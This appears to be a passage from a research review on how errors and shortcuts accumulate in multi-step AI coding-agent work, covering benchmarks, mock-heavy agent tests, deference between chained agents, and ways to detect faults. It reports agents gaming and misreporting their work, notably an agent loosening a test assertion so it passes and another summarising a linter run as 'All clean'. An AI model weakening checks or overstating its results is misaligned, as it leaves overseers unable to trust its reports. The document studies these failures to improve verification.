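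The share of checkpoints at which agents passed all core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The core rate was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the start and 5.4 times at the end, which implies that the isolated rate fell from about 26% to about 7%. Poor early decisions may have caused some of this decline. But later requirements may also be harder, and if an agent crashed partway through a problem, all its remaining checkpoints counted as failures. To measure the effect of early decisions alone, researchers would have to give agents the same late requirements but start them from clean code.

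### Declining code quality and hidden shortcuts

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the programs changed. Their "erosion" score is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that comes from functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function with 100 lines and 20 paths, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 25 lines and 2 paths each, which weigh 10 apiece, its erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%.

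That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The average for 473 open-source Python repositories was 0.34. A second score, verbosity, measures the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. It averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the repositories. Erosion increased five times as fast between checkpoints in the agents' code as it did between sampled commits (saved changes to the code) in the repositories, and verbosity increased six to seven times as fast.

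The comparison is uneven because a checkpoint isn't equivalent to a commit. The agents were building small programs from scratch in a few large steps, while the sampled commits came from the whole history of projects that people maintain. The two groups differ less in how often quality declined at all. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories that the researchers could compare, while verbosity rose in 75.5% and 68%, respectively.

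In one example of building around an early decision, Opus 4.7 wrote the main function of a resource-management tool in 38 lines, using a standard library to read the user's command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. New requirements led the agent to change a simple design into a repetitive one. The function contains no stubs or false claims, and anyone who reads it can see the problem.

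Poor structure was also a weak predictor of whether the program worked. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, practically zero. Erosion's correlation with the cost of that checkpoint was 0.167, so eroded code was slightly more expensive to extend. Program length predicted both the pass rate and the cost better than erosion did.

When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A reviewer who looks for shortcuts in untidy code may therefore spend time on code that works and miss failures in tidier code.

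### SWE-STEPS: starting from clean code or from the agent's own

Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, made the comparison that *SlopCodeBench* lacks. Their dataset, SWE-STEPS, contains 168 sequences of 3 to 11 real pull requests each, drawn from six Python projects. In the isolated setting, the agent handles each request on a fresh copy of the human-written code. In the sequential setting, it handles the requests in order, and its own code and the conversation carry over to the next request. In a third setting, it receives all the requests at once as a single document.

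After each attempt, the researchers run the tests and return any error messages. The agent has up to three rounds per request. In the sequential setting, tests from earlier requests still apply, so the agent can find out if it has broken a working feature. A request counts as solved if the new tests pass and no existing test breaks.

All five models solved fewer requests when they had to continue from their own work. The results below come from a subset of 15 sequences with 80 requests.

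| Model | Isolated | Sequential | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Agents' solve rates drop by 7.5 to 22.5 percentage points when they handle requests in sequence rather than in isolation. On a larger subset of 276 requests, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56.5% to 36.6% and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini from 43.5% to 25.7%. The size of the drop also depends on the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 18 fewer requests in sequence than in isolation, and ten of those came from one project, a tool for translating between SQL dialects. In another project, it solved two more in sequence.

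The abstract of the conference version of *Beyond Isolated Tasks* attributes the difference to past mistakes that spill over into later work, but the researchers' failure analysis points to another cause. They used Gemini 3 Pro to classify the 45 requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in sequence. In 20 of them, the agent had worked on an earlier request instead of the current one.

In one example, the third request was to fix an error in a function that reads nested data. The agent saw a log of passing tests from the first request, mistook that for its current assignment and rewrote a feature it had already finished. This confusion can't happen in the isolated setting, and 20 such failures are enough to account for the whole drop of 18. The agent inherited a misleading conversation, and its earlier code may have been fine.

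An experiment with Aider, another coding agent, supports this reading. Shastry and colleagues cleared the conversation after each request but apparently kept the accumulated code. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 38.5% of the tests for new behaviour in isolation, 21.4% in sequence, and 37.8% in sequence with the conversation cleared. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini also recovered most of its loss. These averages need checking, because the project-by-project figures printed beside them are identical to those for a different setting in another table. If they are right, most of the harm came from the text that carried over and little came from the inherited code.

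The sequences limit how much harm inherited code could do, because only 48.7% of them contain a request that depends on another. In the rest, an agent could take a shortcut in the first request and never need that code again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often agents build on their own faulty code, though it is good evidence that scores on isolated requests overstate how well agents perform in a long session.

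### Feedback after every change

The agent never sees a test result in *SlopCodeBench* and always sees one in *SWE-STEPS*. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback directly, over sequences of up to 100 change requests. The agent first builds a server that stores and returns records, such as users and orders, for other programs. Each request calls for five changes, such as adding a type of record or renaming a field. The programs grew to as many as 6,000 lines. After every request, the researchers test the server against the current specification, and the run ends if the agent can't pass.

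Without feedback or a second attempt, runs ended quickly. GLM-5, the best of the seven models, passed an average of 6.2 rounds, counting the initial build, in its best harness. Several models averaged less than one round, so they usually failed before the first change request, too early for accumulated shortcuts to be the cause.

Many of the faults were easy to overlook. Agents often made the rules for acceptable data too strict or too loose, for instance by accepting an empty value in a required field. The instructions covered this case and stayed in the agent's working folder throughout. A server with this fault keeps running and answers ordinary requests correctly. A developer without thorough tests would probably have asked for the next change, and the agent would have built on the faulty rule. The benchmark can't show whether a later request would have exposed the fault, because the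 run stops at the first failure the agent does not repair.

Sobal and colleagues then returned detailed error messages and allowed two further attempts per request. In the OpenCode harness, GLM-5's average rose from 4.5 rounds to 57.0. Allowing even more attempts helped the stronger models, although most of the benefit came within the first five. The seven models tested were GLM-5 and six versions of Qwen, Kimi, Devstral and Nemotron, all of them open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Sobal and colleagues considered the leading commercial models too expensive to include, so the averages may not apply to those models.

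The amount of detail in the feedback mattered as much as the chance to try again. When the agent learned only that some test had failed, GLM-5's average dropped from 57.0 rounds to 10.7, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 39.4 to 2.8. An intermediate check that rejects work without explaining what is wrong may therefore expose a fault without getting it repaired.

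## Repository studies of mocks and stubs in agent-written tests

*SlopCodeBench* and *StaminaBench* supply their own tests and run them on complete programs. In ordinary projects, agents write many of the tests, and an agent's test may use a mock in place of the missing component.

### How a mock hides a missing component

In the invoicing service, the exchange-rate function always returns 1.0, although a dollar is worth 0.90 euros. In stage 3, the agent writes code that multiplies each amount by the exchange rate, then writes a test. Because real rates change daily, the agent replaces the exchange-rate function with a mock that always returns 0.90. The test creates an invoice for 100 dollars and checks that the total is exactly 90 euros. It passes because the multiplication is correct.

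This test uses a foreign-currency invoice and checks the exact amount, so it would expose the stub if the stub ran. But the mock replaces the stub, so the stub never runs and the first factor in the four-condition formula is zero.

The test report now has a line like "converts dollar invoices to euros: passed". The agent that starts stage 4 reads this line and concludes that currency conversion works. But the test shows only that the total is right if the exchange-rate function returns 0.90, and nobody has checked that it does. If the mock is in the shared test setup code, the stage 5 test may use it too and would then no longer be end-to-end.

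A mock can also hide a wrong assumption about a component that does exist. Suppose someone replaces the stub with a real online service that quotes dollars per euro and returns 1.11. The invoice code multiplies 100 by 1.11 and bills the customer 111 euros. The mocked test still passes because the agent based both the code and the mock's reply on the same wrong assumption.

### Why programmers use mocks

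Programmers have good reasons to accept this risk. Databases, web services and file systems make tests slow and unpredictable, while mocks make tests fast and repeatable. Mocks can also simulate situations that are hard to produce with the real component. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment program that should try again when the bank's server does not respond. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. A faulty version ignores the acceptance and contacts the bank a third time. It still correctly reports that the payment went through, so a test of the output passes.

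The test catches the fault because it also requires exactly two calls to the mock bank. This kind of check, on how the program uses a mock, is called a mock assertion. To run the same test with a real bank, a tester would have to make the bank's server time out at the right moment. More mocks therefore do not by themselves mean worse tests.

### How often agents add mocks

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 GitHub repositories, written mainly in TypeScript, JavaScript or Python. All the repositories contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They attributed 48,563 commits to agents because the author or co-author field named a coding agent.

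To find mocks, the researchers searched the test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "fake" or "spy". The search covers every kind of stand-in for a real component, so it is broader than this report's definition of a mock. In a manual check of 100 flagged commits, 94 did add a stand-in.

Agents added or changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Of the agents' 11,035 test commits, 36% added mocks, compared with 26% of the 158,326 other test commits.

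Projects differ in how much they use mocks, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors to the same repository.

| Share of test commits that add mocks | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories together | 36% | 26% |
| Median of 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| Median of 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

By the researchers' own measure of effect size, the difference was small in the more active repositories and negligible in the others.

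The counting method may have widened the gap, because a commit counts if it has even one new name. Large commits are therefore more likely to qualify, and agents may simply write more tests per commit. The method may also have narrowed the gap, because some developers use an agent without mentioning it in the commit, and their work is counted in the comparison group.

Some agents add mocks because the project's instructions call for them. In the home-automation project Home Assistant, 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks, and the instructions for agents include the line "Mock external APIs". The browser-automation project browser-use forbids mocking anything except the language model: "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!" Agents still made five commits there that added mocks, and two of them did not seem to fit the exception.

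Agents also appeared to use fewer kinds of stand-in. One kind, a "fake", is a simplified working version of a component, such as a small database held in memory. Agents had added something named a fake in 32% of the 496 repositories where they had added mocks, and other contributors had done so in 57% of them. But the other contributors had usually made more test commits, which gave them more chances to use each kind.

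Hora and Robbes did not assess the quality of the tests or check whether the real components worked. Their figures show that agents often write tests in which a missing component could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

### What agents put in their mocks

Ning and colleagues compared generated mocks with ones that people had written and checked. Their benchmark, MockBench, has 59 Java and 106 Python tasks from 25 open-source projects. For each task, they took a working test suite for a correct program, removed the mocks, the scripted replies and the mock assertions, and asked a model to restore them.

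The researchers tested six language models on their own and three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro and had five minutes per task to run the tests and revise their work. The researchers removed the code of the real dependencies to imitate cases where it is unavailable, so the agents couldn't compare a mock with the component it replaced, which an agent can often do in an ordinary build.

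Running the tests helped the agents write tests that passed. On the Java tasks, 44% of DeepSeek's tests passed when it worked alone, compared with 71% to 89% for the agents. But the agents' mocks were not consistently more accurate. On the Python tasks, DeepSeek alone scored 64 out of 100 for reproducing the scripted replies, while the agents scored 49 or 50. With ten minutes instead of five, the agents produced more passing tests, but the accuracy of their mocks did not improve.

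In a task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests between services, the original test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database version. Claude Code first asserted one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once". The test passed, but it could no longer detect extra calls.

Other mocks returned values that were too simple. In a task from the configuration tool Apollo, the original mock returned "true" for one combination of inputs and "false" for others, while an agent's version always returned "true". In a task from the financial library TqSdk, the original mock returned a realistic series of numbers with some values missing, while the agent's mock returned a series of ones. The test passed because it checked only the length of the result.

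Ning and colleagues classified the errors in generated test suites that ran successfully. A suite could have several kinds of error. Of the agents' faulty suites, 66.67% in Java and 81.54% in Python had errors in their mock assertions, and the most common error was a missing assertion. When DeepSeek worked alone, wrong or missing scripted replies were more common, affecting about 70% of its faulty suites.

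*Executable but Unfaithful* concludes that agents often get a test to pass by weakening or dropping its checks. The Zipkin case is a clear example. The percentages are weaker evidence, because an agent may never have written the missing assertion. The sample also looks small, since the percentages fit 18 of 27 Java suites and 53 of 65 Python suites. The abstract mentions 660 failures, but 660 is also the total number of attempts, with DeepSeek and three agents each attempting 165 tasks.

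A further experiment measured what the weaker checks would miss. The researchers made small changes to how each program used its dependencies, such as repeating a call, removing one or passing a wrong value. They kept only the changes that the original mock assertions caught and the output checks missed. On the Python tasks, DeepSeek's passing tests caught 97.5% of these faults, and the agents' caught 70% to 90%. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek's caught 69% and the agents' caught 60% to 71%.

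These faults were in the code that calls the mocked component. A test suite could catch all of them and still pass if the component itself were missing, so the results do not measure the danger in the invoicing example. They are relevant to a different danger, which is that if a later stage introduces a fault into the calling code, a weakened test may miss it. Some loosening is reasonable, though, since a test that requires an exact number of calls can also fail after a harmless change.

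### An installer test that could not fail

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report finding a stand-in that made a test in their own software meaningless. Their system runs agents in loops and accepts a step as finished only when a separate check approves it. Before a release, they asked two commercial coding agents that had not written the code to audit it.

One of the tests concerned a platform's policy on installing software. It queried a stub "written to agree" instead of a real platform, so it would pass even if a real platform refused the installation.

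Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term "self-attestation" for this problem, in which a check applies a strict rule but the thing under test supplies the answer. The audit found three such checks in parts of the system that shared no code, even though the team had spent the previous weeks studying this type of fault. Their remedy is to take the answer from a source the thing under test can't control. This is a case report on one system, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

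### Running the test against the real component

The most direct way to expose a misleading mock is to remove it and rerun the test. In the invoicing service, the total would then be 100 euros instead of 90, and the test would fail.

Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the value of this when they first ran their system with real coding agents from several providers. One agent failed every task, while three others succeeded at the first attempt. The researchers had misconfigured the failing agent, so it had no permission to write files. While looking for the cause, they found two faults in their own released software. In one, the system started an agent program with options the program rejects. In the other, it withheld a setting that a program needed to load its configuration. In both cases the agent ran but did nothing, and the system's log did not show why.

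The case also shows how easily people can misread a failure. The researchers note that they could have published the first result as a finding about another company's product.

Real components can make tests slow or expensive. A live exchange rate also changes daily, so a test that uses one has no fixed correct answer. If the test allows for these changes by accepting anything within 15% of 90 euros, it will also accept the stub's 100 euros.

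Running tests on one machine may also leave problems on others undetected. In the software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built, three groups of tests began with a condition that would have crashed on any platform but their own, before any test in those groups started. The full suite passed on their machine. A tool that examines code without running it found the fault.

### Contract tests

A contract test checks a mock and the real component against the same specification. The specification might require the exchange-rate function to return euros per dollar, give 0.90 for a particular past date, and report an error for an unknown currency. Developers run these cases against both the mock and the real function. The stub fails because it returns 1.0, and a service that quotes dollars per euro fails too. The invoice tests can keep using the mock, so they stay fast.

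The method depends on a specification that is correct and strict enough to reject the stub. If the contract requires only a positive number, the stub passes. An agent that writes the contract after the stub may even record the stub's 1.0 as the correct rate. If the team runs the cases only against the mock, they learn nothing about the real function.

A contract test also does not check whether the rest of the program uses the component correctly. The invoice code might request the euro-to-dollar rate when it needs the dollar-to-euro rate. If the mock returns 0.90 for every request, the invoice test still passes, and the real function can still meet its contract. At least one test has to run the invoice code with the real function to find this fault.

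### Breaking the component on purpose

A reviewer can also change the exchange-rate function to return 5.0 and run all the tests. If none fails, no test depends on what the real function returns. The reviewer doesn't need to know the correct rate. The experiments on pseudo-tested Java methods applied the same idea to whole projects.

Bhardwaj and colleagues disabled the code that makes tools available to agents, and three security tests in their own test suite still passed. One of these tests required that no tool accept a file path, which is trivially true when there are no tools. An earlier search of 2,811 test functions had found 14 that could pass because they had nothing to examine.

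Making the exchange-rate function return a wrong value is a better way to check whether the tests depend on its result than deleting it. If a reviewer deletes the function, even a mocked test may fail, because some mocking tools report an error when the function they should replace does not exist. The reviewer could mistake that failure for evidence that the tests depend on the function's result.

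Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a similar effect in the checks that their system applies to agents' work. They damaged files by emptying them or filling them with meaningless text, and repaired the checks that accepted such files. The repaired checks rejected all 171 damaged files. They then left the checks unchanged and tried subtler damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content, such as a program module in which every function did nothing. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 files, or 23% (95% confidence interval 14% to 35%).

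The second kind of damage is closer to what an agent leaves when it writes stubs. The initial count was 21 of 67 files, but the researchers reviewed all 21 by hand and excluded seven that still met their requirements despite the damage. For example, one requirement was that tests contain no fixed delays, and emptying the tests had removed the delays.

Deliberately breaking a component shows whether a test detects the change, but not whether the component was correct to begin with. For example, a test that converts euros to euros expects a rate of 1.0. The test fails when a reviewer changes the function to return 5.0, so the function appears to be tested, but the test passes with the original stub because the stub returns 1.0.

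The method can also miss faults in the tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged the agents' work but not the code that evaluated it, so their experiments could not have revealed the self-attested checks, which the auditors found by examining the code.

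## Experiments on whether the next agent corrects or adopts an error

Tests are one safeguard against an early shortcut, and the agent that takes over the work is another. It may notice the fault and repair it, or it may take the earlier agent's word and build on it. Suppose the agent in stage 2 of the invoicing project reports "currency conversion: complete" and a new agent starts stage 3. The new agent might adopt the error for any of three reasons:

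- Missing evidence: it receives only the report and can't open the exchange-rate function.
- Deference: it can read the function and see the constant 1.0, but it goes by the report.
- Role: its instructions are to compute invoice totals, and nothing asks it to check earlier work.

Depending on the reason, the agent may need access to the source, a different way of receiving the message, or an explicit duty to check. Most experiments on this use short chains of language models that answer questions. Researchers either plant an error in one agent's output or track the mistakes the agent makes on its own.

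### Receivers that cannot see the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted an error where later agents had nothing to check it against. Their four-stage chain extracted the facts from a maths word problem, set up the calculation, computed the result and formatted the answer. Each stage saw only the previous stage's output. They added a false step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output and ran 120 problems on each of four small open-weight models.

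With Qwen3-14B, the chain solved 57% of the problems without the planted error and 21% with it. When all three later stages also received the original problem, the chain solved 60% despite the error. Most of the gain came from the stage right after the error, since giving the problem to that stage alone raised accuracy to 53%. The gain came from the problem's content rather than the longer prompt, because accuracy dropped to 19% in a control where the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank.

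Adding an "inspector" agent raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points more when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. With both Qwen models, inspectors that could not see the problem changed no answers.

Some of the improvement was unrelated to the planted error. Showing Qwen3-14B's later stages the problem also raised accuracy from 57% to 87% when there was no error, because those stages had lacked information they needed. A single call to the same model solved 83% of the problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the error had no measurable effect. The experiment therefore supports the missing-evidence explanation for three small models run with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off.

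Phi-4, another of the four models, also showed signs of deference. Even though every later stage was shown the problem, Phi-4 scored 21 points higher when the researchers replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line.

### Receivers that have the evidence and follow the message anyway

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied deference directly in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent received the draft with the evidence needed to check it and gave the final answer. The 750 tasks came from five benchmarks. BIRD requires SQL database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts, and the share that were wrong ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD. The second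 agent was GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 or Qwen3.6-Plus.

Each receiver also did every task three times alone, with the evidence but no draft. The researchers counted a task as solvable if at least two answers were right. This baseline separates receivers that the draft misled from those that would have failed anyway.

Across all combinations of receiver and benchmark, receivers that saw the draft got 297 of 2,667 solvable cases (11.1%) wrong. The highest error rate was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD. These rates include tasks where the draft was right, so the risk from a wrong draft is higher. A follow-up on HotpotQA used only solvable tasks with wrong drafts. GPT-4o-mini got 17 of 64 wrong, DeepSeek 10 of 64 and Kimi 3 of 70. Without the draft, they got 1, 1 and 0 wrong, respectively.

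Gong and colleagues audited 82 cases in which a receiver lost a correct answer, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver gave the sender's specific wrong answer. The researchers also rewrote drafts to reverse their conclusions. On HotpotQA tasks where the original draft was correct, receivers' accuracy was 91% with no message, 96% with the original draft and 57% with the rewritten one.

In one HotpotQA task, the question was which of two directors is from the US. According to the evidence, Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek wrote that the draft "oddly picks" Wang, but then also chose him "for consistency". Agents also ignore contrary evidence in recorded runs of longer tasks.

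The stated source of a wrong draft made no detectable difference to how often the receiver deferred to it. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini followed 17 of 64 wrong drafts when the prompt attributed them to a teammate, 16 when it attributed them to an unverified tool, and 18 when it named no source. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft did not make it less likely to follow a wrong one either. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

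Lost correct answers are only part of the damage. The table shows what GPT-4o-mini did as the receiver when the draft was wrong.

| Benchmark | Wrong drafts | Followed the error, could not solve the task alone | Followed the error, could solve the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 92 | 84% | 9% |
| MuSiQue | 70 | 66% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 38% | 23% |
| DROP | 22 | 86% | 9% |

In most cases the receiver had the evidence but lacked the skill to use it, and none of the three explanations covers this problem. GPT-4o-mini also wrote these drafts, so some of the matching errors may be the same mistake made twice. Long coding tasks often use one model throughout, so they could have the same weakness.

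### Which interventions helped

Drafts also helped, because receivers often failed without them. When evidence was available, the help and harm nearly cancelled out, with an average effect of −0.6 points per draft (95% confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3). A good intervention therefore has to remove wrong drafts while keeping correct ones.

Accuracy improved the most when Gong and colleagues told the receiver exactly where a wrong draft conflicted with the evidence. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning that pointed to the wrong place did not help. This is a best case because the researchers already knew which drafts were wrong.

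In a more realistic version, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged suspicious drafts, and the system intervened only on those. On BIRD, 92% of the drafts it flagged were wrong, but it missed 39% of the wrong drafts. The table shows the final accuracy on all tasks.

| What happened to flagged drafts | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Receiver refined its own answer | 42.0% | 54.6% | 76.1% |
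| Receiver answered first, then reviewed the draft | 43.3% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| Same receiver, draft hidden | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Different model, draft hidden | 49.3% | 61.4% | 76.9% |

The margins of error are about ±7 or 8 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most drafts were right, only 35% of the flags were correct. Hiding flagged drafts from the same receiver lowered accuracy slightly, and hiding every draft would have lowered it by 22 points.

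Switching to a different model gave the best results, partly because some of the replacements were stronger. But GPT-4.1-mini, which was about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini overall, also did better than GPT-4o-mini on the BIRD tasks with wrong drafts. This comparison favours GPT-4.1-mini, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and so had already failed those tasks. The result is still a reason to have a different model review the work, since it may miss different errors.

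### Planners, executors and critics

A team can also make checking part of the next agent's job. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the task with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. The executor and critic could both see the question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on programming (PythonIO), logic (LogiQA) and general exam subjects (AGIEval). The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, listed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the tables.

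A repair means a role replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and damage means it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor damaged | Critic repaired | Critic damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

The repair rates are probably low because the denominator includes answers that needed no repair. Barrak describes the table as covering all the experiments, but every percentage works out to a whole number of cases if the denominator is all AGIEval questions that the model handled in that role. On that reading, the Claude executor repaired 79 of 789 answers, although only about 160 of them were wrong. It fixed roughly half of the wrong plans, compared with about one in seven for Gemini and one in twelve for GPT-4o. These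 are rough estimates, and Gemini mostly followed stronger planners, whose remaining errors may have been harder to fix.

When GPT-4o filled all three roles, the executor and critic made no net improvement on the planner's accuracy of 89% on PythonIO and 71% on LogiQA, but accuracy on AGIEval rose from about 60% to 77%. With a GPT-4o planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, accuracy on PythonIO reached 99%. Gemini also scored 99% on those questions by itself, so it may have solved them independently without finding the planner's mistake.

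Barrak credits structured handoffs with accuracy gains of up to 36 points. The largest gain was on PythonIO with Claude in every role, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude's accuracy as planner, before any handoff, was already about 96%, so most of the gain must have another cause, perhaps a different prompt or answer format.

Gong and colleagues' newer results make the low damage rates less reassuring. If a receiver copies a wrong plan that it could have corrected, Barrak's method counts the failure as the planner's error and records no damage by the receiver. Comparing the receiver's results with what it achieves alone reveals such cases, which still occur with newer models. On BIRD, GLM-5 as a receiver failed on 26% of the questions it could answer correctly alone. Stronger senders make fewer mistakes, but receivers still copy some of them.

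The evidence on the role explanation is indirect. Every receiver on BIRD was told that the draft might be wrong and to correct it if needed, yet BIRD had some of the highest rates of lost answers. On HotpotQA, an instruction to prioritize the evidence over the draft reduced GPT-4o-mini's errors only from 17 to 16 of 64. Telling a receiver to check is therefore not enough to prevent copying. To find out how much it helps, researchers would need to give the same receiver the same evidence and change only whether its job includes checking.

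An agent that rejects an answer may not find the right one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tracked answer changes in debates between agents and in single agents reviewing their own work. In the debates, agents changed their answers about 1% to 21% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Across both methods, 53% to 94% of the changes led to a wrong answer. Nearly all of these replaced one wrong answer with another, so they did little direct harm. GPT-4.1's accuracy on competition maths rose from 37% to 45% over the debate, although 84% of its changes led to a wrong answer. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), even when the next agent was given the correction, it failed to pass it on in 33% of the cases where the error was caught.

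### Predicting the final effect of an error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a model meant to predict an error's final effect from measurements of individual agents. They run each question twice, once with a planted error and once without. A language model compares the two versions of every agent's input and output and scores the difference from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucinations.

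From these scores, Yu and colleagues fit two matrices for each agent:

change in input = A × changes in the material the agent receives

change in output = M × change in input

The matrix A describes how the original error and other agents' messages combine in the agent's input, and the matrix M describes how much of the change the agent passes on. REPA applies these matrices in the order the agents run, using each agent's predicted output as part of the next one's input. It treats each round of a feedback loop as a separate step.

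With only one kind of error and one route through the workflow, REPA multiplies the size of the error by the fraction each agent passes on. Suppose the planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.6. If the first agent passes on 80% of a change and the second passes on 50%, the predicted change in the final output is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If the error can take several routes, REPA adds their contributions. REPA can represent an agent that passes on little of an error, but because all the coefficients are zero or positive, it can't represent a correct message that cancels a wrong one.

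The tests covered six workflows and three Qwen models. REPA ranked conditions by how strongly they passed on errors, and the rank correlation with the measured order was 0.83 to 0.85. A direct regression from the initial error to the final output reached 0.36 to 0.58. The size of the change was much harder to predict, with an average error on the 0-to-1 scale of 0.22 to 0.24 for REPA and 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

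These predictions are about changes in content, which may not make the final answer wrong. The scoring model also received a description of the planted error, with instructions not to treat it as evidence, so the scoring was not fully blind.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on answers separately. When the planted error was in material that all the agents shared, accuracy across the six workflows fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. An agent with a clean copy of the material can sometimes outweigh one with a bad copy, but no agent has a clean copy when the error is shared.

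The effect of a shared error also varied with how the agents were connected. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages across many links, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a few rounds of feedback. The workflows also used different role prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. An early shortcut in a code repository resembles the shared error because every later agent works with the same files.

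Yu and colleagues also adapted the method to locate faults by looking for an agent whose output had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain. It found a disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that considered only how much each agent's output had changed. However, the disabled agents had instructions to produce placeholders, and the check tested only whether an output had real content. It might catch a function marked "not implemented", but would pass a placeholder exchange rate of 1.0 because it looks plausible.

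### What carries over to long coding tasks

The question-answering results apply best to parts of a handoff that can't be run, such as plans, research notes and summaries. An agent can also check code by running it. The stage 3 agent could call the exchange-rate function to convert dollars to euros and see that it returns 1.0, whatever is written in the report. Gong and colleagues' receivers wrote SQL but never saw the result of running it, so the BIRD experiments did not test this safeguard.

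Code can still carry errors from one step to the next. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in sequence, had agents retry later bugs from a correct version of the code. They fixed 318 (48%) of the 663 later bugs they had previously failed to fix. Earlier patches more often left out something a later fix needed than overwrote working code. Random variation between attempts may explain some of the recoveries, but this is better evidence that inherited code causes harm than the *SWE-STEPS* results, where leftover conversation explained much of the drop.

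An agent can also run a check and misread the result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code. The agent kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line shows the linter finished and changed nothing, but does not rule out errors. The paper recommends that progress records for long tasks keep the evidence beside each claim and list unfinished checks separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that the next process compare the starting and final versions of the code and run the relevant tests itself before accepting a task as done.

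## Studies of recorded agent runs

The question-answering experiments used short chains, and in many of them the researchers planted the errors. To study errors that agents make on their own in longer tasks, researchers collect complete records of finished runs and mark where each went wrong. These records are especially useful for studying shortcuts that surface but are not repaired, because they show both the sign of trouble and what the agents did next.

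### How Wang and colleagues coded 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. Who&When supplied 88 of them, in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. In 29 of these, an orchestrator directed agents that browsed the web, read files and wrote code. In the other 59, a manager assembled a group of agents with job titles.

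A language model, Claude, read each record in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. The most important ones covered:

- Origin: the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure.
- Propagation: the later points at which agents reused the faulty information.
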